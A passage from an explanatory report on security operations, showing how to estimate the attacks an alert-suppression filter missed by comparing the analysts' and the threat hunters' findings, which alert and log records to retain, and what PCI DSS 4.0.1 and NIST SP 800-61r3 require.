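Suppose that in one month analysts find 9 attacks through the queue. Hunters, working separately, find 5, and 4 of these are among the analysts' 9. The queue therefore caught 4 of the hunters' 5 attacks, or 80%. If hunters' finds are typical of all attacks, the queue also caught about 80% of the unknown total *N*:

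4 ÷ 5 ≈ 9 ÷ *N*

*N* ≈ 9 × 5 ÷ 4 ≈ 11

The estimated total number of attacks is the number found by one channel times the number found by the other, divided by the number found by both. Here that is 9 × 5 ÷ 4, or about 11. The two channels found 10 different attacks (9 + 5 − 4), so about one remains undiscovered.

With such small numbers the estimate is very rough. If the overlap were 3 instead of 4, the estimated total would be 15, and if it were 5, the estimate would be 9. Investigators also have to match the attacks correctly. If they fail to notice that two reports describe the same intruder, they will undercount the overlap and the estimate will be too high.

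The calculation assumes that an attack found by one channel is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is often false, because a noisy attack is easier to find through either channel. The overlap is then larger than it would be by chance, and because the calculation divides by the overlap, the estimate is too low.

Shared blind spots are the extreme case. Suppose another 11 attacks used a technique that neither the detection rules nor the hunters' searches could reveal. The counts would still be 9, 5 and 4, and the estimate 11, but the true total would be about 22. A third channel that relies on the same logs wouldn't help.

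The SOC's choice of second channel therefore matters a lot. The overlap will be too large if hunters start from incidents the analysts have already found, and too small if they look only where the queue found nothing. Tracing known incidents back can't serve as a second channel because it can't uncover unknown attacks. Reports from account owners, which revealed two of the attacks at the supercomputing centre, are more useful because they rely on different evidence.

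The estimate also covers attacks that raised no alert, so it doesn't measure the filter alone. To get closer to the filter's miss rate, investigators would have to trace every attack and count only those that raised one.

### What the SOC has to keep

A SOC can't run most of these checks on alerts it has deleted. It should keep at least the following:

| Record | Why the SOC needs it |
|---|---|
| Original alert, as it was before any merging | To reopen it, rerun it or match it to a later incident |
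| Version of the rule or model that suppressed it | To find other alerts affected by the same fault |
| Reason for closure, and who or what closed it | To distinguish a careful investigation from an automatic closure |
| Surrounding logs | To judge whether the alert came from an attack |
| Expiry date on each suppression rule | To make someone check whether the reason for it still holds |

For sampled alerts, the SOC must also record the chance of selection. Planted alerts need a label that analysts can't see.

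The alerts take up little space. At an assumed 5 kilobytes each, the 9,500 suppressed alerts a day would come to about 17 gigabytes a year. The logs cost much more to store. A billion logged events a day, at 500 bytes each, would come to about 180 terabytes a year before compression. The organisation may have to delete logs sooner than alerts, but an old alert may be impossible to judge without its logs. The retention period should cover both the length of an attack and the time before anyone discovers it.

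### What the standards require

PCI DSS 4.0.1, the security standard for organisations that handle payment cards, requires them to review security events daily, along with logs from critical systems and systems that handle card data. Since 31 March 2025, they have had to use automated tools for these reviews. They must also deal with any anomalies the reviews identify and keep audit logs for at least 12 months, with the latest three months immediately available.

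Twelve months is long enough to trace most of the attacks described here, if someone discovers them in time. However, the requirement covers audit logs, so a SOC that wants to check its filter also has to keep suppressed alerts and the reasons for closing them.

NIST's incident response guide, SP 800-61 Revision 3 (April 2025), is non-binding, so it imposes no retention period. It organises its advice around NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. The examples NIST publishes with that framework include continuous monitoring with a SIEM and regular manual review of logs from technology that automated tools can't monitor well enough.

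Both documents therefore allow automated review, and PCI DSS requires it. But PCI DSS doesn't require an organisation to measure the miss rate of its automated tools. The SOC in the worked example could meet the daily review requirement without knowing whether its filter suppressed one in ten attack alerts or nine in ten.
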